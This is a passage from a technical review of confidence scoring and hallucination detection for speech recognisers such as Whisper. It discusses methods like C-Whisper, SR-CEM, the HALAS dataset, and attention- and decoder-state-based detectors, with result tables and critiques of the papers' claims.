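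That change would leave the area under the ROC curve (AUC-ROC) at 0.725. AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct word has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5. AUC-ROC depends only on how the scores rank the words, and that ranking is enough for marking the most doubtful tenth of a transcript. A reader who sees "0.9" next to a word also needs the scores to be well calibrated.

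A related measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, can be high simply because most words are right. In Wang and colleagues' tests on medical dictation, raw probabilities scored 0.95 on this measure but had an NCE of 0.01, hardly better than giving every word the same score.

### Confidence estimation modules

A confidence estimation module (CEM) is a small network that developers attach to a finished recogniser. Li and colleagues trained theirs as follows:

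1. Run the recogniser on recordings with known transcripts, and keep the eight best transcripts of each.
2. Compare them with the reference. Label each token 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is a substitution or an insertion.
3. For each token, give the module the token itself, the decoder's internal state and its current summary of the encoded audio.
4. Adjust the module so that its output approaches the labels, and leave the recogniser unchanged.

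The module added only 0.4% to the size of the recogniser. On clearly recorded audiobooks, it raised the NCE of word scores from 0.269 to 0.350, after both kinds of score received the same calibration correction. The module helped more when Li and colleagues added a language model by shallow fusion. The language model lowered the WER from 7.5% to 6.8%, but the NCE of the raw probabilities dropped to 0.103, while the module's fell only to 0.337.

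Wang and colleagues instead weakened the prior inside a transducer by hiding a fifth of the earlier tokens during training. The ECE of the transducer's raw probabilities fell from 0.27 to 0.14, but the NCE stayed at 0.01.

Labelling tokens can mark a correct word as wrong. If the recogniser splits "morning" into "mor" and "ning" and the reference splits it into "morn" and "ing", both tokens count as errors. In *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2021) therefore labelled whole words and trained the module to score each word at its last token. They also gave the module the encoded audio and up to eight rival transcripts. On Google voice searches, the NCE was 0.241 for raw probabilities, 0.269 for a module with token labels, 0.367 with word labels and 0.425 with the rival transcripts as well.

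### Retraining Whisper as a scorer

A CEM starts with random weights and learns from features that its developers picked. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, started from a network that already relates sound to text. Their scorer, C-Whisper, is a copy of Whisper that produces confidence scores instead of a transcript:

1. Remove the copy's last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and add a new layer that produces one number between 0 and 1.
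2. Transcribe the training recordings with the original Whisper, and label each word as correct or incorrect.
3. Feed the copy the audio and the finished transcript together. Use the number at the last token of each word as the word's score.
4. Adjust the copy's decoder to match the labels, and leave its encoder unchanged.

Aggarwal and colleagues trained the scorer on about 1,700 hours of English from Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading short texts aloud. They tested it on other Common Voice recordings and on eight collections not used in training. They compared it with the lowest token probability in each word, which was the best of the simple formulas they tried, and with a CEM modelled on Qiu and colleagues'. One component of that CEM was a substitute because the original is not public. The table gives each method's NCE and the WER of the transcripts it scored.

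| Test recordings | WER | Lowest token probability | CEM | C-Whisper, tiny | C-Whisper, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 10.1% | 0.313 | 0.389 | 0.388 | 0.541 |
| Audiobooks, clear | 2.6% | 0.163 | 0.253 | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Audiobooks, harder | 5.3% | 0.183 | 0.302 | 0.338 | 0.455 |
| VoxPopuli | 7.1% | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.167 | 0.226 |
| CHiME-6, dinner parties | 25.5% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.332 | 0.411 |
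| Fleurs | 6.3% | 0.159 | 0.179 | 0.192 | 0.257 |
| Audiobooks, French | 8.6% | 0.106 | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.380 |
| Audiobooks, Italian | 17.7% | 0.099 | 0.077 | 0.056 | 0.281 |
| Audiobooks, Portuguese | 7.9% | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.164 | 0.257 |

The large version had the best result in every row. On the dinner party recordings, it ranked a correct word above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for the lowest token probability. Size does not explain the whole advantage, because the tiny version has fewer weights than the CEM (39 million against 96 million). Whisper's earlier training on far more audio probably helped C-Whisper with unfamiliar recordings.

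Two of the paper's claims are too strong. The abstract says that the tiny version surpassed the CEM on all eight unfamiliar collections, but it did worse on Italian by every measure. The paper also says that the CEM consistently outperformed raw probabilities, but its AUC-ROC was lower on five of the nine collections. Aggarwal and colleagues recalibrated all the scores before computing the NCE, so the table shows how informative the scores are, but not whether a raw score of 0.9 from C-Whisper means a 90% chance that the word is correct.

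C-Whisper needs only a recording and a transcript, so it can also score transcripts from other recognisers. Without further training, the large version had an NCE of 0.526 on the output of an unnamed company's transcription service, compared with 0.296 for the service's own confidence scores. The tiny version had an NCE of 0.219.

Each word's score depends only on the words up to that point, so "minutes" can't change the score of a "fifteen" before it, whereas in a lattice it could. When Aggarwal and colleagues let the large version use later words too, its average NCE on the English collections fell from 0.399 to 0.321. They suspect it fell because Whisper had learned to work without later words. The gap narrowed as training continued.

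### Scores from the beam search

Jia and Van hamme's method, SR-CEM, scores each word using five numbers that beam search already produces: the word's log probability, the worst rank among its tokens, the number of tokens in it, and separate totals of the log probabilities of the words before and after it. A network with about 400 weights combines these numbers, without using the audio or the recogniser's internal state. The table compares SR-CEM's word scores with the mean of the raw token probabilities.

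| Test recordings | ECE, raw | ECE, SR-CEM | MCE, raw | MCE, SR-CEM | AUC-ROC, raw | AUC-ROC, SR-CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clear | 1.67% | 0.35% | 17.91% | 8.17% | 0.931 | 0.899 |
| Audiobooks, noisy | 2.54% | 0.64% | 24.76% | 5.58% | 0.926 | 0.891 |
| CHiME-6, dinner parties | 10.79% | 3.42% | 23.59% | 7.46% | 0.828 | 0.829 |
| Common Voice, scorer trained on audiobooks | 23.84% | 18.62% | 47.21% | 32.78% | 0.792 | 0.778 |
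| Common Voice, scorer trained on Common Voice | 23.84% | 2.27% | 47.21% | 12.15% | 0.792 | 0.891 |

Calibration improved in every row, but the ranking of words improved clearly only in the last row. On both sets of audiobooks, a program that marked the lowest-scoring words would probably find more errors using the raw probabilities, even though averaging is a weak way to combine them. With a transducer, SR-CEM lowered the AUC-ROC from 0.908 to 0.768. Jia and Van hamme accept this loss to get more reliable scores.

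The method also has to learn from recordings like those it will score. In the fourth row, its NCE was −0.198, worse than giving every word the same confidence. Word length mattered here too. Without each word's token count, the MCE on clear audiobooks rose from 8.17% to 17.21%, almost as high as for raw probabilities. Jia and Van hamme did not compare SR-CEM with C-Whisper.

### Overconfidence in noise

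In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) measured how noise affects the token probabilities of a medium-sized English Whisper model. They mixed 400 sentences with wordless noise that had the frequencies and rhythm of speech. The speech ranged from 10 decibels (dB) louder than the noise to 18 dB quieter.

The WER rose quickly once the noise was louder than the speech, but calibration did not deteriorate until the noise was 5 to 10 dB louder than the speech. Up to that point, Whisper's probabilities fell as its errors increased. In the loudest noise, 22.4% of all tokens were wrong but had a probability of at least 0.7.

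To correct this, Huo and colleagues trained one small network to flag tokens that were likely to be wrong despite a high probability, and another to choose a temperature above 1 for each flagged token. A temperature of 2 turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, which lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.75.

| Speech relative to noise | ECE before | ECE after | Confident errors before | Confident errors after |
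|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB louder | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to 5 dB louder | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to 5 dB quieter | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| 5 to 10 dB quieter | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| 10 to 15 dB quieter | 0.112 | 0.061 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| 15 to 18 dB quieter | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

The correction roughly halved the calibration error in the loudest noise but doubled it where the noise was slightly louder than the speech. Only about 30% of the tokens that the first network flagged were confident errors, so the correction also lowered the confidence scores of many correct tokens. Across the three noisiest ranges, the equal error rate for telling correct tokens from incorrect ones fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%.

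Huo and colleagues removed obvious hallucinations before the analysis, partly by using the average log probability and the no-speech probability. Their results therefore don't show how high Whisper's confidence is when it fabricates a whole sentence.

### Correct guesses and missing words

All these scorers learn to predict correctness, so they tend to pass lucky guesses. Suppose the recogniser writes "fifteen" under lorry noise in many training recordings and is right nine times in ten. If the scorer gives these words a confidence of c, its average penalty is:

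−0.9 × log c − 0.1 × log(1 − c)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.33, when c = 0.9. A score of 0.5 might warn a reader that the sound did not determine the word, but its penalty is 0.69, so training pushes the score of the guess towards 0.9. A larger network or more recordings would only bring the score closer to 0.9.

Words that the recogniser left out get no score, because the transcript contains no token to attach one to. Bondarenko and colleagues point out that a recogniser could look better at flagging its errors by leaving out most of the words it is unsure of, although its WER would rise. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, a later version of the CEM also estimates how many words are missing.

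### Does access to the audio help?

A scorer that receives the audio could still learn to give lower scores where the sound is unclear. Most words are hard to guess reliably, so guesses made under noise are usually wrong more often than clearly heard words. Some correct guesses would also get lower scores as a result.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. Their scorer received the transducer's encoded audio from around the moment it wrote each token, and the token itself. It had an NCE of 0.40 on medical dictation, and still reached 0.36 with the encoded audio alone. But encoders also carry information about which words are likely, as Glazer and colleagues found in Whisper, so part of that 0.36 may come from the prior. Wang and colleagues did not report results for a scorer given only the text, which would have shown how much the audio added.

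Meripo and Konam made a more direct comparison by training two versions of a network to detect whether a short segment of a doctor–patient conversation contained a transcription error. One version received the transcript and the recogniser's confidence scores, and the other the transcript and the audio. Using audio instead of confidence scores lowered the share of wrong decisions from 29.8% to 26.2%, and from 27.2% to 23.0% for errors in medical terms. The audio therefore contained some information that the confidence scores lacked, but the network judged whole segments and could not identify which word was doubtful.

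The audio made little difference to Huo and colleagues' correction, which reduced the ECE in loud noise by 0.0502 with audio and 0.0485 without it. Their network received only one summary of the first three seconds of each recording, which might reveal general noise but not a lorry passing during a single word. C-Whisper can use the encoded audio for every word, so it is better placed to learn when noise affects a particular word, but Aggarwal and colleagues did not test it with the audio removed. None of these experiments compared the scores of correctly guessed words with those of clearly heard ones.

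## Detecting fabricated words in real recordings: the HALAS tests

The confidence scorers above were trained on words labelled only right or wrong, so they treated a misheard drug name and an invented sentence as the same kind of error. To test whether a program can find fabrications specifically, researchers need transcripts of real recordings in which listeners have marked the words with no basis in the sound. Most earlier tests used noise, silence or artificially damaged speech instead. HALAS, the dataset by Barański and colleagues, has such marks for 3,611 clips of real speech.

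### Choosing and marking the clips

The clips come from Earnings-22, a collection of 119 hours of calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. The speakers come from 27 countries, and the recordings are divided into 57,390 short segments. Barański and colleagues ran seven recognisers on every segment and looked for the ones on which the recognisers disagreed most:

1. Discard segments that Earnings-22 tags as inaudible or in a foreign language.
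2. Remove repeated words and phrases from the transcripts, so that a recogniser stuck in a loop does not dominate the comparison.
3. Compute the WER between each pair of transcripts of a segment, using one as the reference for the other, and take the average.
4. Rank the segments by this average and choose clips from the top.

Ten paid annotators then listened to the clips and marked every word or phrase in the original outputs that had no phonetic counterpart in the audio. They ignored the reference transcripts, which they often found to be wrong. Two annotators worked on each clip independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

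The first two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, if each annotator marked 30% of the transcripts, they would agree on 58% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.87 would mean that they actually agreed on about 95%.

The annotators judged each clip by itself, so the HALAS labels count some correct guesses as fabrications. One clip lasts 0.36 seconds, and its original transcript is "Good afternoon." Five of the seven recognisers wrote exactly that, but the annotators marked "afternoon" as fabricated, presumably because the clip ends before the speaker says it.

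The labels are less certain where the sound is unclear. The third annotator, who also corrected the reference transcripts, marked 14% of the examples as inaudible. If lorry noise covers a number, a listener can't tell whether a transcribed "fifteen" resembles the spoken word.

### Rates on the hardest clips

The hallucination rate in the table is the share of clips in which the annotators marked a fabrication. The last column shows how many of a recogniser's fabrications were among its ten most common phrases.

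| Recogniser | Hallucination rate | WER | Ten commonest phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 41.1% | 48% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 31.5% | 59% |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 29.4% | 37.3% | 66% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 110.5% | 34% |
| Canary-1B | 33.6% | 48.5% | 44% |
| Parakeet | 33.7% | 42.9% | 83% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 74.2% | 53% |

(The paper also gives a count of 1,518 clips for Whisper large-v2, which would be 42.0%.)

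These rates don't describe ordinary use, as Barański and colleagues acknowledge. They chose about 6% of the segments because the recognisers had trouble with them. Many of the clips are also extremely short, which gives a recogniser little audio to work with.

The counts do show that Whisper large-v3 fabricated text in at least 858 of the collection's 57,390 segments, or 1.5%. The true figure is probably higher, because people checked only some of the segments. Selection by disagreement also misses any fabrication that all the recognisers share. If all seven write "thank you" over the same cough, their agreement puts the segment at the bottom of the ranking.

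Such agreement is quite possible, because the recognisers fabricate many of the same phrases. Thirteen phrases appeared in the lists for all seven recognisers, including "you", "okay", "thank you", "yeah" and "and". On average, the ten most common phrases made up 55% of a recogniser's fabrications, and the thirty most common made up 75%. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* had already found a recurring set of phrases in Whisper's output for recordings without speech. Some of the rarer fabrications also seem to come from online videos. In a 1.2-second clip where the speaker says only "Hello everyone", Whisper large-v2 added "and welcome back to my channel".

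An extra "okay" and an invented sentence count equally in these rates. Barański and colleagues therefore used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to grade how much each fabrication changed the meaning. Most fabrications by Parakeet, CrisperWhisper and Whisper large-v3 were minor, but more than a quarter were severe. For Whisper large-v2 and the two Canary models, over 38% were severe.

*Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to measure harm. Its benchmark, SHALLOW, compares the transcript with a reference text and scores differences in wording, sound, grammar and meaning separately. In one medical example, a recogniser turned "i can not rotate my neck" into "i can rotate my neck". One word in six is missing, but the meaning score is 60.8, where 100 is worst. Writing "i can not breathe" for "i cant breathe" gives a WER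 of 67% but a meaning score of only 11.2.

SHALLOW helps developers see which errors matter, but it never uses the audio. Its "phonetic fabrications" are wrong words that sound like the right ones, which this report calls mishearings. The missing "not", like any omitted word, cannot be marked in the transcript.

### Detectors for Whisper large-v3

In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) used the HALAS labels to compare ways of detecting fabrications by Whisper large-v3. Each detector classified clips by whether their transcripts contained any fabrication. They trained the detectors on 2,866 clips and tested them on 745 clips from other calls. The test clips were all longer than a second and had at least three words.

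Precision is the share of flagged clips that contain a fabrication. Recall is the share that the detector flags out of all clips with a fabrication. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last row is calculated for comparison from the estimate below that about 15% of the test clips contained a fabrication.

| Detector | F1 with a reference transcript | F1 without one |
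|---|---|---|
| Whisper's three warning signs | – | 23.6% |
| Text features | 62.8% | 37.7% |
| Language model with a prompt | 58.7% | 32.8% |
| Decoder states | – | 62.1% |
| Text features and decoder states together | 68.3% | – |
| Flagging every clip | – | about 26% |

Even a classifier that Jasiński and colleagues trained to combine the three numbers Whisper's own code checks did slightly worse than flagging everything. They conclude that these numbers cannot separate fabrications from the general effects of poor sound.

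The text features that need a reference transcript include the WER, the share of wrong characters and several measures of similarity in meaning. Without a reference, the classifier used features such as the number of characters per second, the share of very common words and how predictable the text is to a small language model. The best single reference-free feature was characters per second, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 68.2%, where chance is 50%. It helps because a recogniser sometimes writes more words than anyone could say in the time.

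A list of phrases that Whisper often fabricates had an AUC of 77.6% when the program could check that the phrase was missing from the reference transcript. Without the reference, the AUC fell to 53.8%, close to chance, because callers also say some of these phrases, such as "thank you".

One feature did compare the words with the sound. In forced alignment, a separate speech model finds the most likely time in the recording for each word of the finished transcript and scores how well the words fit. This score had an AUC of only 60.8%, even though an invented phrase should fit badly. One likely reason is that a single score for the whole clip mixes an invented word with many real ones. The aligner also has to place every word somewhere, and correct words in a noisy clip fit badly too. The result is discouraging for this score, but it doesn't rule out better ways of testing a word against its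 own stretch of audio.

For the language model test, Jasiński and colleagues began with a prompt from Atwany and colleagues that explains how fabrications differ from mishearings. Given the reference and Whisper's output, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both had an F1 of about 41%. Switching to Gemini 3.0 Flash raised it to 49.3%, adding Whisper's usual phrases to the prompt raised it to 56.2%, and adding ten examples from the training clips raised it to 58.7%. Newer language models might do better with a reference, but without one they can't detect a good fabrication by checking whether the sentence makes sense, because it does.

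### Reading the decoder's internal state

The most useful detector for a new recording read Whisper's decoder states, the vectors the decoder computes as it generates each token. Glazer and colleagues had already found that the state at the end of a transcript carries information about the transcript's quality. Barański and colleagues reached an F1 of 53.1% on the same test clips using that final state from one layer, and 56.1% using it from three layers.

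Jasiński and colleagues used the states from every token instead. They trained a small network on the human labels, feeding it the whole sequence forwards and backwards. The network had a precision of 58.1% and a recall of 66.7%, which gives the F1 of 62.1%. In the text of the paper, they report 65.5% and say that this beats the text classifier, but 65.5% is the cross-validation result. On the test clips, the text classifier did slightly better, though unlike the decoder detector it needed a reference.

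It isn't clear what the detector picks up from the decoder states. They depend on both the sound and the words already written, so the detector may have learned to recognise decoding difficulty, whatever the cause. States taken right after the decoder reads the encoded audio did no better in cross-validation than states taken after it reads its own text.

The signal also seems hard to trace to a particular word. In simpler tests, averaging the states over all tokens worked better than taking their highest values. Jasiński and colleagues infer that a fabrication shifts the states broadly rather than sharply at one point. HALAS marks exactly which words are fabricated, but all these detectors judge whole clips.

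Combining the text classifier's estimate, the decoder detector's estimate and the length of the clip gave the best result, with a precision of 71.0% and a recall of 65.7%. This combination needs a correct reference transcript, because the text classifier does. It could help a developer compare recognisers, but it cannot mark doubtful passages in the transcript of a new recording, which has no reference.

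The text classifier, the language model and the decoder detector all caught the same 39% of the fabrications, mostly invented phrases of several words. All three missed another 12%, almost all of them single function words such as "was" or "The". Even the decoder detector found only 59% of one-word fabrications. Many inserted function words are harmless, but an inserted "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Jasiński and colleagues say that such insertions can't be distinguished from spoken words without the audio.

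### When fabrications are rare

A detector's precision depends on how common fabrications are. The results for the combined detector show by how much.

For every 100 clips with a fabrication, the detector catches 65.7 and misses 34.3. Since 71% of its alarms are right, it also raises 26.8 false alarms, which brings the total to 61.1 mistakes. Its accuracy was 90.7%, so it made mistakes on 9.3% of all clips. Dividing 9.3% by 0.611 shows that about 15% of the test clips had a fabrication. That is about 557 clean clips for every 100 with a fabrication, so the false-alarm rate is 26.8 out of 557, or 4.8%.

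If the same detector runs on 10,000 clips of which only 1% contain a fabrication, it will flag 66 of the 100 fabrications and about 476 of the 9,900 clean clips. Only 66 of its roughly 542 alarms, or 12%, will be correct. The table repeats the calculation for the decoder detector and for a fabrication rate of 5%.

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 15% | Precision at 5% | Precision at 1% |
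|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, needs a reference | 65.7% | 4.8% | 71% | 42% | 12% |
| Decoder states | 66.7% | 8.6% | 58% | 29% | 7% |

A fabrication rate near 1% is realistic, since Koenecke and colleagues found fabrications in 1.4% of their interview segments. At 1%, the decoder detector would miss a third of the fabrications, and a reader would have to check about fourteen marked passages to find one fabrication, so most readers would probably stop checking.

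The calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same. The rate might well be lower on ordinary speech, because HALAS contains the clips that recognisers found hardest, but it could also be higher on an unfamiliar kind of recording. Nobody has measured it on ordinary calls. If 1% of clips contained fabricated words, the combined detector could flag no more than about 0.7% of clean clips, a seventh of the rate in the test, for half of its alarms to be right.

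The same effect can inflate F1 in a test on artificial recordings. Barański and colleagues ran their three-layer detector, trained on HALAS, on recordings with added non-speech sounds. F1 rose from 56.1% to 77.3%, and they conclude that the detector generalises and that HALAS is the harder test. But much of the increase comes from fabrications being more common in the artificial recordings. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 46% of those recordings contained one. Recall did improve, from 58.5% to 73.3%, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from about 9% to 14%.

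### Attention patterns in speech LLMs

*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) tests a related approach on two speech LLMs, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. As a speech LLM writes a transcript, the attention of some of its heads (parallel units that each compute their own attention weights) normally moves through the recording in step with the words. In one fabricated transcript, the attention of one such head stopped following the speech and returned to the first moments of the audio.

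The detector takes four measurements from each head at every token:

1. The share of attention that goes to the audio, compared with the share that goes to the words already written.
2. How similar the attention to the audio is from one token to the next. Attention that is stuck in one place gives a high value.
3. How widely the attention is spread over the audio.
4. How widely the attention is spread over the text.

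A simple classifier combines the measurements, each averaged over the whole transcript. Waldendorf and colleagues trained it on 40,000 recordings in four languages from VoxPopuli, a collection of political speeches. They tested it on other VoxPopuli recordings and on telephone conversations from CallHome.

The comparison scores measure uncertainty using only the probabilities of the written tokens or the spread of probability over the possible tokens. Results are given as the area under the precision–recall curve, where a perfect score is 1 and random guessing would score about the share of clips that contain a fabrication.

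| Speech LLM and test | Clips labelled as fabricated | Best plain uncertainty score | Attention, all measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, VoxPopuli | about 3% | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Voxtral-3B, VoxPopuli | about 3% | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2-Audio, CallHome | 20.6% | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Voxtral-3B, CallHome | 15.8% | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Attention was clearly better on speeches like the training data, but plain uncertainty was better on the telephone conversations. For Voxtral-3B, a version with only 99 selected measurements did better on CallHome, at 0.64, and lost little on VoxPopuli. With fewer measurements, the classifier was probably less able to learn peculiarities of the speeches.

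Waldendorf and colleagues think that plain uncertainty works well on CallHome because noisy conversation makes the models less certain. They may be right, but the higher scores don't prove it, because fabrications were several times as common in CallHome as in VoxPopuli. More frequent fabrications raise this measure for any detector that is better than chance.

The alarm threshold did not transfer for Qwen2-Audio. On CallHome, its attention detectors flagged between 67% and 79% of the clips, depending on which measurements they used, although only about 21% contained a labelled fabrication. The scores still ranked the clips fairly well, so a new threshold would help, but setting one requires labelled recordings of the new kind. On speech translation, detectors trained on transcripts were barely better than chance.

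The labels are weaker than those in HALAS. Waldendorf and colleagues marked 1,950 outputs by hand and found 142 fabrications. They then chose a rule that labels an output as fabricated if its WER and SHALLOW's score for meaning add up to more than 0.7. On the hand-marked outputs, 97.9% of those the rule labelled as fabricated were fabrications, but it found only 44.3% of all the fabrications. It labelled 1.1% of the English VoxPopuli clips as fabricated. If it performed the same there, the true rate would be about 2.4%, which is still low enough for false alarms to be a serious problem.

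A head can attend to a noisy stretch of audio that doesn't show which word was spoken, so the share of attention on the audio is not a direct measure of acoustic evidence. The program computes the measurements for each token before averaging them, so a version that marks single words seems possible. Waldendorf and colleagues tested only whole outputs, and only for severe fabrications.

### Sparse features in Whisper's encoder

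The methods above look at the part of the model that writes the text. Aparin and colleagues looked for signs of fabrication in Whisper's encoder, which runs before the model writes any text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For Whisper large-v3, each vector has 1,280 numbers and the set has 10,240 features, of which only 50 are active at a time. Researchers use this method because individual features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers.

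They averaged the features over each clip and trained a simple classifier to predict whether Whisper would produce text. On clips without speech, the classifier had an AUC of 0.80 averaged over the encoder's layers, compared with 0.77 when it used the original numbers. With 50 to 100 features, it did nearly as well as with all of them.

Aparin and colleagues labelled these clips without listeners, counting a clip as a fabrication if its text would pass Whisper's checks on no-speech probability and average log probability. This is reasonable for recordings without speech, but the classifier therefore learned to predict the outcome of those checks. It has not been shown to find an invented phrase next to real speech, as the HALAS detectors had to.

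Adjusting ten features in the last encoder layer of large-v3 achieved most of the drop in fabrications described earlier. It lowered the fabrication rate to 29.0% and raised the WER on clear audiobooks from 2.11% to 2.38%. Adjusting a second layer as well lowered the fabrication rate only to 27.3%, but raised the WER to 3.70%. On one collection of Chinese speech, the share of wrong characters rose from 9.3% to 59.9%. Aparin and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder's training data contained no Chinese.

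Calm-Whisper, which retrains a few attention heads in the decoder, did better on the one noise collection that both methods used. Its fabrication rate was 15.5%, compared with 19.9% for the two-layer adjustment, and its WER was 2.19%. The encoder features, as used here, are unlikely to help with a single word covered by noise, because the classifier averages over the whole clip and a lorry passing during one word would barely change the average.

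## Testing whether a word depended on its own audio

The detectors in the HALAS tests assess whole clips, so they cannot show whether a particular word came from the sound. An experimenter can test this more directly by changing the sound and checking whether the transcribed word changes. Three experiments from 2026 do this. One gives recognisers an unusual phrase that sounds like a familiar one, and the other two silence single words in real recordings.

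### Familiar phrases and their sound-alikes

A mondegreen is a misheard phrase that makes sense by itself, such as "kiss this guy" for the song lyric "kiss the sky". *MondegreensEval* (Kang, 2026) collects 190 pairs of a familiar phrase and its mondegreen: 114 from song lyrics, 41 from conversation and 35 from prayers and other liturgical texts. A speech synthesiser read both versions in the same voice, and Kang added white noise at five levels.

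The test gives the recogniser a spoken mondegreen and checks whether it writes the familiar phrase instead. An output counts as a confusion if its spelling is closer to the familiar phrase than to the spoken one. It must also be reasonably close to the familiar phrase, so that garbled text doesn't count. The baseline is wav2vec2, a CTC model that Kang ran without a language model.

| Recogniser | Confusions, clean speech | Speech 5 dB louder than noise | Speech 5 dB quieter than noise |
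|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 | 4.7% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.4% | 8.9% | 17.9% |
| Whisper medium | 8.4% | 12.1% | 20.5% |
| Whisper small | 8.4% | 11.6% | 18.4% |
| Whisper base | 8.4% | 14.2% | 13.2% |
| Whisper tiny | 8.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |

Kang attributes Whisper's confusions to its language prior overriding the sound. None of the pairs are true homophones, so the audio always contains something that distinguishes the two phrases. But a recogniser can miss a small difference in sound even without a language prior. On clean speech, wav2vec2, which has no language model, confused 9 of the 190 pairs, more than half as many as Whisper's 16 or 17. With moderate noise, wav2vec2 did slightly worse than Whisper large-v3.

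In the loudest noise, wav2vec2's output was so garbled that it rarely resembled either phrase, so there is no useful baseline at the level where Whisper's confusions were most frequent. Expectation also affects the baseline, since Das and colleagues found that the encoders of CTC models learn which words go together.

Playing the familiar phrase would help separate the two explanations. If the sounds were hard to tell apart, recognisers should write "this guy" for "the sky" about as often as the reverse. A strong prior for the lyric should produce errors in one direction only. Kang defines this reverse rate as a check but reports no figures for it.

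The benchmark also has a score based on teacher forcing. The experimenter gives Whisper the same recording with each text in turn and subtracts the log probability of the mondegreen from that of the familiar phrase. In Kang's illustration, the lyric "kiss the sky" gets −12.4 and the mondegreen "kiss this guy" gets −21.8, a difference of +9.4. On clean recordings of the mondegreens, Whisper gave the familiar phrase the higher probability for 72% to 80% of the pairs, depending on the version of Whisper.

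This is hard to reconcile with the confusion rates. Whisper medium favoured the familiar phrase in 80% of the pairs, by an average of 20.3 in natural logarithms, or about 650 million to one. Yet it wrote something close to that phrase, and closer to it than to the mondegreen, in only 8.4% of them. The score may therefore reflect more than a bias towards the familiar phrase. For example, the formula doesn't adjust for length, so a mondegreen with more tokens, or unusual ones, is at a disadvantage whatever the audio. Also, 74 of the pairs differ in at least 40% of their phones, so they don't sound nearly identical. In the loudest noise, Whisper confused roughly a quarter of the 100 closest pairs and less than 5% of the others.

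Kang also tried to weaken the prior by stopping Whisper from using text from earlier segments. The confusion rates did not change, and Kang concludes that the prior is stored in the network's attention weights. Kang presents this as a challenge to internal language model estimation, which treats the prior as separable. But Kang acknowledges that the setting removes only the earlier text. Each test clip contains a single phrase, so there was probably no earlier text to remove, and the decoder could still use the words it had just written. The result is therefore weak evidence about where the prior is stored or whether it can be subtracted.

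### Silencing one word at a time

Sailor and colleagues keep the text fixed and remove the sound of one word. Their measure, the Acoustic Evidence Contribution (AEC), compares how probable the correct word is with and without its own stretch of audio:

1. Use forced alignment to find where the word starts and ends in the recording.
2. Make a copy of the recording in which silence replaces that stretch, with 20-millisecond fades at the edges.
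3. Feed the recogniser the original recording and the correct transcript (teacher forcing), and read the probability of each token in the word.
4. Do the same with the edited copy.
5. Subtract the log probabilities, and average the differences over the word's tokens.

For a word with K tokens, the formula is:

AEC = (1/K) × Σ [log P(token | earlier tokens, original) − log P(token | earlier tokens, edited copy)]

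This test uses the rule for what the audio added to a word, but takes the "before" probability from a recording that lacks only that word. The neighbouring speech and the earlier tokens are the same in both passes, so any difference between the passes can only come from the edit.

Raising e to the power of the AEC gives a ratio of probabilities. Suppose a one-token word has a probability of 0.9 with its sound. If silencing the word lowers this to 0.02, the ratio is 0.9/0.02, or 45, and the AEC is 3.81. If the probability falls only to 0.6, the ratio is 1.5 and the AEC is 0.41. Sailor and colleagues call the sound's contribution high if the ratio is above 2 and low otherwise, so it is high in the first case and low in the second. A ratio below 1 means the word became more probable when its sound was removed.

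They tested six models, ranging from 1.5 to 24.3 billion weights, on TED talks, recorded meetings and audiobooks. From each utterance, they picked one target, either a single word or a phrase of two to four words, for a total of 8,927. They chose the targets to include content words, function words, numbers and words at the edges of utterances.

The effect of silencing a word was mostly local, although it could in principle have spread to the whole transcript, because the encoder combines information from the entire recording. The factor exceeded 2 for 69.8% of the silenced targets, but for only 1.33% of untouched words at least two positions away. The remaining 30.2% of the targets shouldn't all be counted as misses, because a word that the recogniser can predict from the rest of the sentence should have a low factor. The experiment was designed to find out how common such words are.

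Replacing the word with noise or music instead of silence made little difference to how well the measure separated edited words from untouched ones. This suggests that the result wasn't due to a peculiar effect of one kind of replacement.

### Correct words that hardly needed their sound

The table gives the share of correctly transcribed single words with a factor of 2 or less, averaged over the three collections, next to each model's average WER.

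| Model | Correct words with low contribution | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 33.1% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 33.8% | 7.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 36.4% | 9.8% |
| Voxtral Small | 37.5% | 9.1% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 43.7% | 5.2% |
| MERaLiON-3-ASR | 48.7% | 8.1% |

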